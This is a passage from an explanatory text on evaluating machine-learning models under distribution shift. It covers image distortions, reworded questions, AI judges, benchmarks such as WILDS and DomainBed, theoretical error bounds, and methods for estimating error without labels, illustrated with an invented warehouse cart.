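Li and colleagues set the highest severity of each distortion so that either people or a typical vision model would do no better than chance, which is about 6% with 16 classes. This leaves room for future models to improve, but some images may be too distorted for anyone to recognise the object.

The extra training was meant to answer this objection. The model improved on all six distortions, so the altered images still contain information that points to the right class. But a computer may be able to use information that a person can't see. If stickers cover a boat completely, a strip of water at the edge still makes "boat" a good guess. Li and colleagues suspect that the best models do use the background this way. The label is then correct even though the object is unrecognisable. Relying on the background would be dangerous in a cart that inferred an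 empty aisle from the look of the shelves.

Averaging accuracy across severity levels hides the fact that images at some levels are unreadable. Suppose two models score 90% and 80% on each of four readable severities, and both score 6% by guessing on a fifth, unreadable one. Their averages are 73.2% and 65.2%, so the 10-point gap between them shrinks to 8. If the weaker model then learns to guess from backgrounds and gains 20 points on the unreadable severity, its average rises by 4 points, although it is no better at recognising objects.

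Testers should therefore report each severity separately, with human accuracy beside it, and average only the severities at which people still do well. At higher severities, testers can check for safe behaviour instead of recognition. In the written claim for the cart, for example, "stop" is already the right answer for any unreadable frame.

### Several versions of one question

For language models, the counterpart of blur is a change in how a question is asked. Suppose a warehouse uses a chatbot for stock questions, and the testers start from "Bay 3 holds 14 pallets and a lorry takes 5. How many are left?" They can reword the question, mention the lorry first, or call it Bay 7, and the answer is still 9. They can also change the numbers to 17 and 6, which changes the answer to 11. Changing the numbers helps detect a model that has memorised a published question, but the testers then need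 a new answer key. The same goes for shuffling the options of a multiple-choice question, which moves the right answer to another letter.

Somebody must check that each reworded version still asks the same thing, just as people check altered images. In *JudgeSense*, Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026) say they had to withdraw an earlier benchmark of rewordings because one of its templates had swapped the meaning of the two possible answers. Models that answered correctly both times therefore looked inconsistent.

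The testers then group the results by question, because overall accuracy doesn't show how consistently a model answers different versions of the same question. Suppose two models each answer 10 questions in four versions and get 36 of the 40 answers right, an accuracy of 90%. The first model fails all four versions of one question and answers every version of the other 9 correctly. The second fails one version of each of four questions, so it answers every version correctly for only 6 questions.

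*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to questions that most people find easy. One example is to name the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. The exam has 544 questions in 136 families of four. Each family contains one original question and three variations in wording, objects or layout (Faisal, 2026, *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*).

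The five best of the 18 models tested got 96% to 98% of questions right on a single try. When one success in four tries was enough, they solved every family of question variants. When they had to get every variant in a family right on every try, they averaged 85.8%, ranging from 80.5% to 92.4%. Faisal identifies the top scorer as GPT-6.2 Astra. The gap between the lenient and strict scores was 7.6 percentage points for the best of the 18 models and 80.1 for the worst.

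Errors in visual perception caused 73% of the wrong answers. Rojas (2026), in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*, reports that misjudged positions, directions or paths made up 31% and miscounted objects 23%. Giving models more time to reason helped much less with these errors than with text.

Kelly and colleagues kept an original question only if at least one of five models got it wrong at least once in four tries. The 85.8% therefore reflects performance on known weak spots and doesn't estimate how reliably models answer everyday questions. Two of the five models came from Google, two from Anthropic and one from OpenAI, which may slightly favour OpenAI's models. With 136 families, chance could move each of the top five scores by roughly 4 to 7 points either way, so small differences between them mean little.

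Part of the fall from about 97% to 86% also comes from requiring four correct answers instead of one. A model with an independent 97% chance of being right on each try would answer an identically worded question correctly four times in a row only 89% of the time. To measure the effect of the changes themselves, testers need a control in which they ask the original question four times, which they can compare with asking four versions once each. If a model gets all four repeats right on 89% of questions and all four versions right on 80%, the variations account for 9 points.

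### Errors that come from the scoring

Before 2025, many researchers had reported that language models were extremely sensitive to the form of a question. Bellibatlu and colleagues cite a finding that formatting alone could shift accuracy by as much as 76 points. Some of this apparent sensitivity came from how answers were marked. If the right option is "B" and a model writes "the second one, copper", a program that looks for the letter B marks it wrong. Another common method compares the probabilities that the model assigns to the option labels, without using a written answer. Those probabilities depend heavily on how the question introduces the labels.

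Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, tested seven language models on six benchmarks, putting each question into 12 templates. They scored the answers with these rigid methods where possible, and again with an AI judge, a language model that checks whether each response means the same as the correct answer. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, Gemma-2's rigid scores ranged from 25% to 90% across the templates, with a standard deviation of 28 points. With the AI judge, the standard deviation was half a point.

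The templates also changed which model looked best. Hua and colleagues ranked the models under each template and calculated how well the rankings agreed, where 1 means the same order each time and 0 means the orders are unrelated. These are the results for the four models they could score both ways on multiple-choice questions.

| Benchmark | Rigid scoring | AI judge |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 0.30 | 0.92 |
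| OpenbookQA | 0.42 | 0.74 |
| GPQA Diamond | 0.15 | 0.50 |

A correlation between rankings of only four models is a rough measure, but the improvement appears on all three benchmarks. On MATH, a set of mathematics problems, a program that recognises equivalent expressions gave rankings as stable as the AI judge's (0.96 for both), so an AI judge is not always necessary.

Better scoring did not remove all the variation. On GPQA Diamond, a test of difficult science questions, the ranking of models still changed a good deal between templates. For each benchmark, Hua and colleagues also had people mark one model's answers to 50 questions under all 12 templates. The model was right every time or wrong every time on only 73% of questions. This share ranged from 52% on GPQA Diamond to 88% on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions.

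Accuracy can stay nearly constant despite these figures, because gains and losses cancel out. If a new wording makes a model fail 10 questions it used to get right and solve 10 it used to get wrong, 20 results change but its accuracy stays the same. Hua and colleagues are therefore right that rigid scoring had greatly exaggerated the instability of benchmark scores and rankings. But someone who relies on a single answer still has reason to worry about wording.

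### Judges that react to wording

An AI judge is a language model that follows written instructions, so its verdicts could depend on how testers word those instructions. Bellibatlu and colleagues measured this for 25 judges on 880 items. The judges had to decide whether a statement was true, which of two passages was more relevant, or which of two replies was better, or rate a summary's coherence from 1 to 5.

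They separated the effect of wording from ordinary randomness with the kind of control described above. Each judge saw every item four times, twice under one instruction and twice under a reworded one. The effect of rewording is

$$\Delta=\text{agreement across wordings}-\text{agreement with itself on identical wording}.$$

A judge that repeats its verdict on 97% of items and keeps it on 92% after a rewording has a Δ of −5 points. Δ does not measure whether verdicts are correct, so a judge that is always wrong in the same way has a perfect score of zero.

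Rewording reduced agreement on all four tasks, and on two of them the drop exceeded the threshold the researchers had set for a difference that matters in practice. The effect was largest for coherence ratings, at roughly three times the next largest. A 1-to-5 scale leaves more room for change than a choice between two answers, but the effect on coherence was still the largest when the researchers reduced the scale to two values.

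Subtraction works poorly when a judge is very erratic. If the judge agrees with itself only 70% of the time, rewording can't lower that agreement much further, and Δ comes out near zero. Bellibatlu and colleagues therefore draw no conclusion from any judge that repeats its own verdicts on fewer than 90% of items. When they ran one judge inside an agent program instead of calling it directly, its Δ shrank only because the judge had become much less consistent with itself.

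*The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) dealt with randomness by running each comparison 20 times and taking the majority verdict. Two equivalent instructions produced the same majority verdict on 8 of 10 questions for GPT-4o-mini and on 7 of 10 for GPT-4.1-mini. The sample is tiny and the models are small and older, but the result shows that repeating a judgement many times does not cancel the effect of the instruction's wording.

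These results do not overturn those of Hua and colleagues, whose judge had the easier task of matching a response to a known correct answer. Its marks agreed closely with human graders' marks, and replacing Gemini with GPT-4o-mini as the judge barely changed the scores on ARC-Challenge. Every question for the stock chatbot has a definite answer, so the testers could give an AI judge the answer key, use the same instruction for all models and check a sample of its marks by hand. If they want ratings of tone or clarity, they should collect them under several wordings of the instruction and report how much the ratings change.

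## Measuring error on labelled data from a new setting

Testers can blur a frame or reword a question without collecting new data, but to measure out-of-distribution error they need labelled cases from a setting that is new to the model, such as a second warehouse. Nobody may use those cases to train or choose the model.

### Splitting the data by setting

Suppose the cart's developers now have labelled frames from five warehouses, A to E. The easy way to get a test set is to shuffle all the frames and set a fifth of them aside, but this measures the wrong thing. Neighbouring video frames are nearly identical, so most test frames would have a near-copy in the training data. Even without near-copies, the score would describe warehouses that the model already knows, while a buyer wants to know how it will do in a sixth. The developers should instead proceed as follows:

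1. Decide what will differ in use (the place, the time, the device or the population) and split the data by that. All the frames from one warehouse go on the same side.
2. Train on A, B and C.
3. Use D to choose between candidate models and to decide when to stop training.
4. Test the chosen model on E once, at the end.
5. Report the error in each setting as well as the average.

When the expected shift is over time, the test cases must be later than the training cases. For example, one task in WILDS is to identify buildings and land use in satellite images. Koh and colleagues trained models on images from before 2013, chose between them using images from 2013 to 2015, and tested on images from 2016 onwards.

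The same task shows why step 5 matters. One model got 55.3% of the later images right in the Americas but only 32.8% in Africa. The difference between regions appeared only on the later images, so testing on familiar years would not have revealed it.

The developers also can't learn much about how warehouses differ from a single untouched one, however many frames it supplies. They can hold out each of the five in turn, as long as they make every choice in a round using only the other four. If the scores are 90%, 88%, 85%, 82% and 60%, the average is 81%, but a buyer should know that the system did far worse in one of the five warehouses.

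### Two tasks from WILDS

Koh and colleagues chose the ten datasets in WILDS because ordinary models lose accuracy on them, so the collection can't show how often a new setting causes a drop. They left out several other changes, such as new product categories in online reviews, because many of these caused only modest drops. Two of the ten tasks involve cameras and microscopes:

| | Wildlife photographs | Tissue slides |
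|---|---|---|
| Input | Photo from an automatic camera | Small patch of a lymph node image |
| Answer | One of 182 species | Tumour or no tumour |
| Settings | 323 cameras | 5 hospitals |
| Labelled cases | 203,029 | 455,954 |
| Score in familiar settings | 47.0 | 93.2% |
| Score in new settings | 31.0 | 70.3% |

The wildlife score is the macro F1. For each species, F1 combines the share of the model's identifications that are correct with the share of the real animals that it identifies. Macro F1 averages these scores with equal weight for every species, so a model can't score well by recognising only the common ones.

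Koh and colleagues divided the cameras at random between training and testing. With so many cameras, the new ones should be about as hard as the old ones, so the 16-point drop should come mainly from unfamiliar backgrounds, angles and light. The tissue task has only one test hospital, whose slides might simply be harder. The result on this task also varied a lot between training runs, with a standard deviation of 6.4 points, so a developer who trained a single model could easily have seen 64% or 77%.

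### How tuning on the target spoils the estimate

Each extra test on warehouse E makes the score there less trustworthy. Suppose 20 candidate models all have a true accuracy of 82% there, and the developers test each one on 400 frames and keep the best. If the models make independent mistakes, luck alone will raise the winner's score to about 85.6%. Real models tend to fail on the same frames, which reduces the effect but doesn't remove it.

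Using separate frames from E to choose the model avoids this lucky score but creates another problem. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020) measured this problem in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* using DomainBed, a set of seven image collections that each cover several settings, such as photographs, paintings and sketches. They hid one setting at a time and trained on the others. They compared plain training, which minimises the average loss over all training cases, with eight methods proposed for coping with new settings. They tried each method with 20 random combinations of training options per hidden setting, and ran the whole study three times, training 45,900 networks in total.

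The table gives average accuracy in the hidden settings for plain training and three of the other methods. For the first column of results, the researchers picked the best of the 20 models using spare images from the training settings. For the second, they picked it using images from the hidden setting that they left out of the final score.

| Method | Chosen on training settings | Chosen on the hidden setting |
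|---|---|---|
| Plain training | 67.0% | 68.9% |
| IRM | 66.0% | 69.2% |
| CORAL | 67.2% | 69.1% |
| MMD | 66.8% | 69.4% |

IRM looks for image features from which one rule gives the right answer in every training setting. If its developers had tuned it on the hidden setting, it would have appeared 2.2 points better than a fairly tuned plain model. When both are tuned fairly, IRM is 1 point worse. The distortion was largest on a collection of coloured digits in which colour is a misleading clue, where IRM scored 70.2% with access to the hidden setting and 51.8% when tuned fairly.

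With fair selection, none of the eight methods beat plain training by more than 0.2 points on average. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz also compared plain training with the best published average on four collections, and plain training did better on all four. They suspect that their larger network, varied training images and careful tuning explain this, and note that the same improvements might help other methods. Koh and colleagues got a similar result on WILDS with three special methods. The clear exception was a task on offensive online comments, where one method raised accuracy on the worst group from 56.0% to 70.0%. All the groups in that task appear in the training data, so a method can give more weight to those on which the model is failing.

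The higher scores in the last column of the table are valid for the hidden setting, because the final test images were separate from those used to choose the model. They don't estimate accuracy in a setting that has no labels yet. The operators of the second warehouse could therefore use 100 of their 400 labelled frames to choose a model and the other 300 to test it. That would give them an unbiased estimate of accuracy in their own building, but the seller couldn't quote it to the next customer as an estimate for a different building.

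The evidence on how to choose a model without data from the target setting is mixed. In DomainBed, plain training averaged 67.0% accuracy when the researchers chose models using held-out images from the training settings, but 63.8% when they left out each training setting in turn and chose the options that did best on the omitted settings. Most of that difference comes from the coloured digits. On WILDS, which generally has many more settings, choosing models on separate settings worked as well or better. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz recommend that anyone proposing a training method also specify how to choose its options, and a test report should likewise state how they were chosen.

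### Harder cases or a changed relation

The cart's error rises from 5% in the first warehouse to 18% in the second. The second warehouse may be unfamiliar, or it may be harder, in which case a model trained there would struggle too. To find out, Koh and colleagues train another model on data that include the new setting and test both models on the same new cases. In a task of finding ears of wheat in photographs of fields, the original model scored 49.6% in new countries, and a model also trained on images from those countries scored 63.3%. Unfamiliarity therefore accounts for about 14 points of the original model's errors, and difficulty for some of the rest.

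The same check can show that a model's errors have a cause other than the new setting. On records of police stops in New York, models did much worse for some racial groups and places than for others, and training specifically on those groups and places did not help. Koh and colleagues concluded that the records for those groups and places were noisier, possibly because of biased policing.

Few buyers have enough labelled cases to train a second model. Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, offer a method that needs only enough to test with. Let $R_P(x)$ be the model's error rate on inputs like $x$ in the old setting, and $R_Q(x)$ its error rate on the same inputs in the new one. The method compares the two on an artificial mixture $S$, which gives most weight to inputs that are common in both settings. The rise in error then splits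 into three parts:

$$\mathrm{Err}_Q-\mathrm{Err}_P=\big(\mathbb{E}_S[R_P]-\mathbb{E}_P[R_P]\big)+\mathbb{E}_S[R_Q-R_P]+\big(\mathbb{E}_Q[R_Q]-\mathbb{E}_S[R_Q]\big)$$

The first part is the effect of meeting more of the hard but familiar cases. The second is the effect of a changed relation between input and answer, and the third comes mainly from cases that were rare or absent in training. In this invented breakdown of the cart's results, frames come in three kinds:

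| Kind of frame | Share, first warehouse | Share, second warehouse | Error, first | Error, second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear aisle | 80% | 40% | 2.5% | 2.5% |
| Crowded aisle | 20% | 40% | 15% | 20% |
| New type of forklift | 0% | 20% | – | 45% |

Cai and colleagues weight each kind in $S$ by $pq/(p+q)$, where $p$ and $q$ are its shares in the two settings. This makes $S$ two thirds clear aisles and one third crowded ones, with no new forklifts. On that mixture, the error is 6.7% at the first warehouse's rates and 8.3% at the second's. The total therefore rises from 5% to 6.7%, 8.3% and finally 18%. About 1.7 of the 13 points come from a changed relation, and almost 10 come from the last step, the move from $S$ to the second warehouse's own mixture.

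Cai and colleagues acknowledge that the boundary between the first and last parts is somewhat arbitrary. Crowded aisles make up a third of $S$ but half of the familiar frames in the second warehouse, and this difference adds 2.9 points to the last step that are unrelated to forklifts.

Real images aren't already sorted into kinds, so the testers can train a second model to predict which warehouse each frame came from. This requires no labels for "stop" and "go". Frames whose warehouse this model can't predict are common to both warehouses and count most towards $S$.

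Cai and colleagues tried the method on census data, with a model that predicts whether a person has a job. The results pointed to different remedies:

- One model had learned only from people aged 25 or under and got 66% right in the general population. The method blamed unfamiliar cases. Training on people of all ages raised accuracy to 73%.
- When the training data included all ages but too many young people, the method blamed familiar cases that had become more common. Giving the older people more weight in training raised accuracy from 69% to 80%, without new data.
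- A model from West Virginia scored 70% there and 61% in Maryland, and the method blamed a changed relation. The researchers had left education out of the inputs, and people in Maryland tend to be more educated. Adding education brought accuracy in Maryland up to 70%.

The third case shows that a relation can appear to change because the model lacks an input. The same would happen with the cart on wet floors if its camera couldn't see the water. More pictures wouldn't fix this, but a floor sensor might.

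The method also helps explain why special training often fails. DANN, a training method in DomainBed, makes the model's internal features look alike in the old and new settings. Cai and colleagues found that this reduced the loss from unfamiliar features on satellite images. But the relation between those features and the right answer then changed more from one setting to the other, and DANN did no better overall than plain training.

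### Reweighting the cases already in hand

If the new setting differs only in how common each kind of case is, testers can estimate its error from old test cases. They give each case the weight $q(x)/p(x)$, its frequency in the new setting divided by its frequency in the old one:

$$\mathrm{Err}_Q(f)=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P}\left[\frac{q(x)}{p(x)}\,\ell(f(x),y)\right]$$

Suppose a third warehouse has equal numbers of clear and crowded aisles and no conditions that the first warehouse lacked. Each clear frame from the first warehouse gets a weight of 0.5/0.8, or 0.625, and each crowded frame gets 2.5. The estimated error is half of 2.5% plus half of 15%, or 8.75%. The third warehouse's operators can calculate this before labelling any of their own frames, provided they know how common crowded aisles are.

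The formula can't give a single error estimate for the second warehouse because the first has no frames with the new forklift to weight. The familiar frames contribute 7 points of error, and the forklift frames could contribute anything from 0 to 20, so the estimate is a range from 7% to 27%. A program that rescales the weights to add up to one would hide this gap and report 8.75%, less than half of the measured 18%. The formula also assumes that the relation between input and answer stays the same, so it misses the extra mistakes in crowded aisles.

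Cases that are rare in the test set also make the estimate unstable. Suppose an unlit aisle appears in 5 of 1,000 test frames but in half the frames from a new warehouse. Reweighting the test set to match the warehouse makes each of the five frames count 100 times, so one more mistake among them raises the estimated error by 10 points. Cai and colleagues avoid such extreme weights by comparing the settings on the shared mixture, so their comparison leaves out cases that appear in only one setting.

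### A guarantee that is usually too loose

Mathematicians have tried to limit the error in a new setting without testing there. The best-known result comes from Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*. For a model $f$ that chooses between two answers, it reads

$$\mathrm{Err}_Q(f)\;\le\;\mathrm{Err}_P(f)+\tfrac{1}{2}d(P,Q)+\lambda .$$

The divergence term, $\tfrac{1}{2}d(P,Q)$, measures the difference between the two settings by how often models of the type in question disagree with each other. Any two such models have a rate of disagreement in the old setting and another in the new one, and the term is the largest difference between these rates for any pair. The joint-error term, $\lambda$, is the smallest sum of its errors in the old and new settings that any single model of that type can achieve.

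To prove the formula, let $f^*$ be the model that achieves $\lambda$. Whenever $f$ is wrong in the new setting, either $f^*$ is wrong too or the two disagree, so the error of $f$ there is at most the error of $f^*$ plus their rate of disagreement. That rate is at most $\tfrac{1}{2}d$ higher than in the old setting. In the old setting, it is at most the sum of the two models' errors, because they can disagree only if at least one of them is wrong. Adding these limits gives the formula.

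For the cart, suppose the divergence term is 0.30 and the joint-error term is 0.02. The limit is then

$$0.05+0.30+0.02=0.37,$$

compared with a measured error of 0.18. The guarantee is true, but it allows twice as many mistakes as the cart makes. It has to cover every model of the same type, including those that happen to fail exactly where the warehouses differ.

The limit is looser when testers estimate the divergence from a finite sample of unlabelled frames, because Ben-David and colleagues add a term for sampling error. For a linear model with 1,000 inputs, 100,000 frames from each warehouse and 95% confidence, that term alone is about 2, and the highest possible error rate is 1.

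Nobody can calculate $\lambda$ without labels from the new setting. *From Approximation to Emergence*, a 2026 work on the theory of deep learning, explains why by describing two possible targets that are identical on the old data but differ on some new inputs. No method that learns only from the old labels can guarantee a low error on both. Estimates made without new labels therefore depend on some assumption about how the settings are related.

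### Old and new accuracy often rise together

The limit of 0.37 allows the cart's error in the second warehouse to be anywhere from 0% to 37%. Real models often follow a much tighter pattern. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) trained more than 3,000 models, from simple nearest-neighbour methods to large neural networks, and plotted each model's clean accuracy against its accuracy in a new setting. On many tasks, the points fell close to a straight line once they stretched both axes with $\Phi^{-1}$, the normal-curve function from the formula for randomised smoothing.

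The table gives the $R^2$ for some of these lines. $R^2$ is 1 if every point lies exactly on the line and 0 if the line explains none of the variation.

| Training data | New setting | Models | $R^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | A new collection made in much the same way | 1,060 | 0.997 |
| ImageNet | A new collection made in much the same way | 219 | 0.996 |
| Satellite images before 2013 | Later images, worst region | 162 | 0.984 |
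| Wildlife photos, after earlier training on ImageNet | New cameras | 66 | 0.881 |
| Wildlife photos only | New cameras | 63 | 0.536 |

The models usually lost accuracy in the new setting, but by a predictable amount. Training for longer or on more data of the same kind moved a model along the same line. Pretraining on other data sometimes put models on a different line, as with the wildlife photos.

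The pattern fails on some tasks. On the tissue slides from WILDS, models with 95% clean accuracy scored between about 50% (no better than guessing) and 95% at the new hospital. When Miller and colleagues added one kind of random noise to CIFAR-10 images, $R^2$ fell to 0.44, but it rose to 0.93 when they gave the noise the same statistical structure as the images. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) found in *Accuracy on the wrong line* that noisy training data combined with irrelevant features can reverse the pattern, so that models with higher clean accuracy do worse in the new setting.

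Where a line does exist, researchers use it to ask whether a training method helps specifically with new settings or just makes models better in general. Effective robustness is the distance by which a model's accuracy in the new setting exceeds the line's prediction:

$$\text{effective robustness}(f)=\mathrm{acc}_Q(f)-\text{line}\big(\mathrm{acc}_P(f)\big)$$

Suppose the developers have tested many models for the cart, and the line fitted to their scores predicts 75% accuracy in the second warehouse for a model that scores 90% in the first, and 86% for one that scores 97%. Model A scores 90% in the first warehouse and 80% in the second, so its effective robustness is 5 points. Model B scores 97% and 86%, so its effective robustness is zero. A researcher would want to study model A because of its higher effective robustness. The warehouse should still buy model B, which makes fewer mistakes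 in both buildings.

Effective robustness also depends on which models the researchers used to fit the line, and it means little where the points don't fall close to a line. Miller and colleagues cite work in which pretrained models gained accuracy during further training on a task but lost effective robustness.

### Cases on which better models do worse

Even a close fit to the line may not hold for every kind of case. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, looked for groups of cases within the new setting on which the pattern reverses. They suspected that models with high clean accuracy sometimes get it from shortcuts, such as a typical background, that mislead them elsewhere. Their method, OODSelect, works as follows:

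1. Train hundreds or thousands of models on the same data, with different designs, starting points and training options. The number ranged from 710 for online comments to 4,200 for VLCS, a collection of everyday photographs.
2. Record each model's clean accuracy, and which cases from the new setting it gets right.
3. Fix the number of cases to select, and search for a selection of that size on which accuracy has the lowest correlation with clean accuracy. There are too many combinations to try, so the search gives each case a weight between 0 and 1 and adjusts the weights by following a gradient. A penalty keeps their total close to the chosen number.
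4. Calculate the correlation again on models that played no part in the search. The researchers used 60% of the models for the search, 20% to choose its settings and 20% for this final check.

A correlation of 1 means that the models lie exactly on a rising line, and −1 means they lie exactly on a falling one. Researchers trained 2,980 models on wildlife photos from three camera locations in the Terra Incognita dataset and tested them on 6,122 photos from a fourth. The correlation was 0.89 across all the test photos but −0.77 on a selected 1,000, about 16% of the total. In the researchers' examples, the selected photos show bobcats that are partly hidden or photographed in infrared, while the others show bobcats in the centre of the picture in daylight.

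The chest X-ray result is more striking. Models trained on four collections to decide whether an X-ray showed any abnormality were tested on 71,433 images from a fifth collection, which came from a single institution. The correlation was 0.85 on all the images but −0.83 on a selection of 50,000 (70%).

Most cases can go against the average in this way if the rest go strongly with it. Suppose model A has higher clean accuracy than model B. On 70% of the new images, A scores 75% and B scores 77%. On the other 30%, A scores 95% and B scores 70%. Overall, A scores 81% and B scores 75%, although B is 2 points better on most of the images. A correlation measures how consistently accuracy falls as clean accuracy rises, but not how far it falls, so the loss could be large or small even with a correlation of −0.83.

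In a larger selection of 55,000 X-rays, 68% were labelled with a less common group of lung-lining conditions, compared with 61% of the full set. The share of X-rays with no abnormality was almost the same in both, at 39% and 38%, so a different mix of right answers does not explain the reversal.

Salaudeen and colleagues ran several controls. The correlation stayed positive for random selections of the same size, at 0.89 for 1,000 wildlife photos. For the 1,000 wildlife photos that models most often got wrong, it was −0.24, not far from zero given a standard error of 0.18, so difficulty alone doesn't account for the −0.77. The X-ray result also held, though less strongly, when the search and the final check used different families of network design.

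As another control, Salaudeen and colleagues repeated the analysis with rank correlation, which uses only the order of the models and so limits the influence of a few extreme ones. They conclude that their findings don't change, but their figures support this only for some datasets. The table lists the largest selection they report for each dataset with an ordinary correlation of about −0.3 or lower.

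| Dataset | Share of cases selected | All cases | Selected cases | Selected cases, by rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 77% | 0.85 | −0.46 | −0.32 |
| Online comments | 47% | 0.98 | −0.96 | −0.73 |
| Tissue slides, hospital 5 | 41% | 0.80 | −0.62 | 0.28 |
| VLCS photographs | 30% | 0.95 | −0.33 | −0.43 |
| Tissue slides, hospital 4 | 27% | 0.99 | −0.54 | −0.28 |
| Terra Incognita | 25% | 0.89 | −0.40 | −0.54 |
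| PACS sketches | 6% | 0.81 | −0.30 | 0.35 |

The rank correlation is positive for hospital 5 and the sketches, so the order of the models does not reverse. The headline wildlife figure also weakens by rank, from −0.77 to −0.22, with a standard error of 0.18. The larger wildlife selection in the table gives better evidence of a reversal. The X-ray result is the most secure because its rank correlation is −0.87 at 50,000 images.

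The conclusion is further limited because the method picks its cases after seeing the results. With only two models, anyone can find cases where the worse one wins by picking those that only it gets right. The check on held-out models answers much of this objection, because luck with particular models would not carry over to new ones. But the held-out models were tested on the same photos, so the check can't establish that 16% of next year's photos from the same camera would show the reversal.

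A reversal can have causes other than shortcuts. If someone has labelled a coyote as a dog, the best models will be marked wrong for answering "coyote", while some weaker ones will answer "dog" and match the label. A search for cases on which better models do worse will tend to collect such labelling errors. Hospitals can also differ in what they count as an abnormality. A model that has learned the old hospitals' rule very well would then do worse on the X-rays where the new rule differs, because the relation between input and answer has changed.

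Vision-language models, which had no specific training on these tasks, showed positive correlations of 0.62 or more on the selected cases. This fits the idea that the reversal depends on what models learn from the particular training data. Salaudeen and colleagues warn that the result is not evidence that such models are robust, since they may have already seen the public test images.

To generalise from a selection of images to future cases, testers need a description of the selection that they can apply to new data. Salaudeen and colleagues asked AI models what the selected images had in common. For the wildlife photos, the models gave answers such as frost, motion blur and glare, but the researchers found these descriptions unreliable. A tester could instead write a rule, such as "infrared photos in which the animal is partly hidden", collect new photos that fit it, have people check the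 labels, and see whether the models with higher clean accuracy still do worse.

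## Estimating error when the new data have no labels

The second warehouse can supply thousands of frames a day, but a person has to look at each one to decide whether the cart should stop. Researchers have therefore developed ways to estimate a model's error from unlabelled inputs. Every method relies on an assumption about how the new setting differs from the old one, and its estimate can be badly wrong if that assumption is false.

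### Why no method works for every shift

Suppose a fifth of the frames in the second warehouse show the new type of forklift, and the model answers "go" on all of them. Its accuracy on those frames is 100% if these forklifts always wait for carts and 0% if they never do. The frames, the model's answers and its confidence are identical in both cases, so a method that uses only these must give the same estimate for both. Even the estimate with the smallest worst-case error, 50%, is off by 50 points.

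Collecting more unlabeled frames doesn't help testers estimate error. *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (2026) explains that extra frames show the distribution of inputs more precisely, but not the correct answer for each input. In *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) proved more generally that testers can work out an arbitrary model's accuracy on new data only if their assumptions determine the probability of each answer for every new input.

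Two reasonable assumptions can also give different error estimates for the same frames. In an invented example, a model answers "stop" whenever it detects a dark shape ahead. In the first warehouse, 20% of frames call for a stop. Dark shapes appear in 90% of those frames and 10% of the others, so the model's error rate is 10%. Overall, 26% of frames in the first warehouse contain a dark shape, while in a new warehouse 50% of frames do.

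- Under label shift, stop frames have become more common but look the same as before. Half the frames must now call for a stop, and the error is still 10%.
- Under covariate shift, dark shapes have become more common but mean the same as before. About 31% of them are harmless, and the error rises to 16.7%.

The table lists the assumptions behind the main methods.

| Method | What testers measure | What they assume |
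|---|---|---|
| Reweighting old test cases | How common each kind of input has become | Inputs and answers are related as before |
| Average confidence | The model's mean confidence | Confidence still matches accuracy |
| Average thresholded confidence | The share of inputs below a confidence threshold | That share still matches the error |
| Agreement | How often several models give the same answer | Agreement and accuracy change in the same way |
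| Confidence optimal transport | How far the predictions are from the old mix of answers | Each answer is as common as before |

*Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) points out that researchers have mostly studied error estimates for unlabelled data under strong assumptions about where the change comes from. In practice, moving a system to a new site can bring busier aisles and a dirty lens at the same time.

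### Average thresholded confidence on the cart

A model's confidence is the probability it assigns to its own answer. The simplest method averages this over the new frames and takes the result as the accuracy, but neural networks are often overconfident. Garg and colleagues' method, average thresholded confidence (ATC), instead sets a threshold using labelled frames from the old setting:

1. Take 1,000 labelled frames from the first warehouse that the developers did not use in training. The model gets 950 right, so its error is 5%.
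2. Sort the frames by confidence and put the threshold just above the 50 lowest, so that 5% of frames fall below it. Suppose the threshold is 0.80.
3. Run the model on the 400 frames from the second warehouse, ignoring their labels. Suppose its confidence is below 0.80 on 48 of them, or 12%.
4. Predict an error of 12%, and so an accuracy of 88%.

The measured accuracy is 82%. ATC predicts 48 mistakes where the model makes 72, so it misses a third of them.

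The model may be right on some of the 48 frames below the threshold. Suppose that in the first warehouse it is wrong on 30 of the 50 low-confidence frames. The 20 right answers below the threshold then cancel out the 20 mistakes above it. If it is wrong on 38 of the 48 in the second warehouse, there are 10 right answers below the threshold and 34 mistakes above it, so the estimate is off by 24 frames, or 6% of the 400. Rescaling the model's confidence, a common remedy for overconfidence, would not change this estimate, because with two possible answers the frames stay in the same order of confidence.

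Garg and colleagues found an artificial problem in which the balance always holds. One feature determines the answer, and a second is only a clue to it. If the clue becomes less reliable and nothing else changes, ATC estimates the new accuracy correctly. But if the first feature no longer takes its strongest values, ATC can overestimate accuracy.

They also tested ATC on real models. The table gives the average difference between estimated and true accuracy, in percentage points, after rescaling the confidences.

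| Change | Average confidence | ATC |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, natural shifts | 6.0 | 0.8 |
| CIFAR-10, artificial corruptions | 11.9 | 3.9 |
| Satellite images from WILDS | 12.8 | 2.7 |
| Subtypes absent from training, four collections | 21.6 to 29.9 | 6.6 to 18.3 |

The last row is closest to the cart's situation, since a new type of forklift is a subtype that was absent from training.

### Agreement between models

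Models' accuracy on new data often follows a straight line when plotted against their accuracy on the old data. Testers need labels from the new setting to fit that line, but they can measure how often two models agree without labels. In *Agreement-on-the-Line*, Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022) found that when the accuracies of neural networks lie close to a line, the agreement rates of pairs of networks do too, and the two lines nearly coincide.

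Suppose the cart's developers have several models. Some pairs of models agree on 90% of frames in the first warehouse and 74% in the second, and others agree on 97.5% in the first and 90% in the second. On the same stretched axes as before, the line through these points predicts that the cart's accuracy will fall from 95% in the first warehouse to 84% in the second. This is closer to the measured 82% than ATC's prediction of 88%, but only because of the figures chosen for this example.

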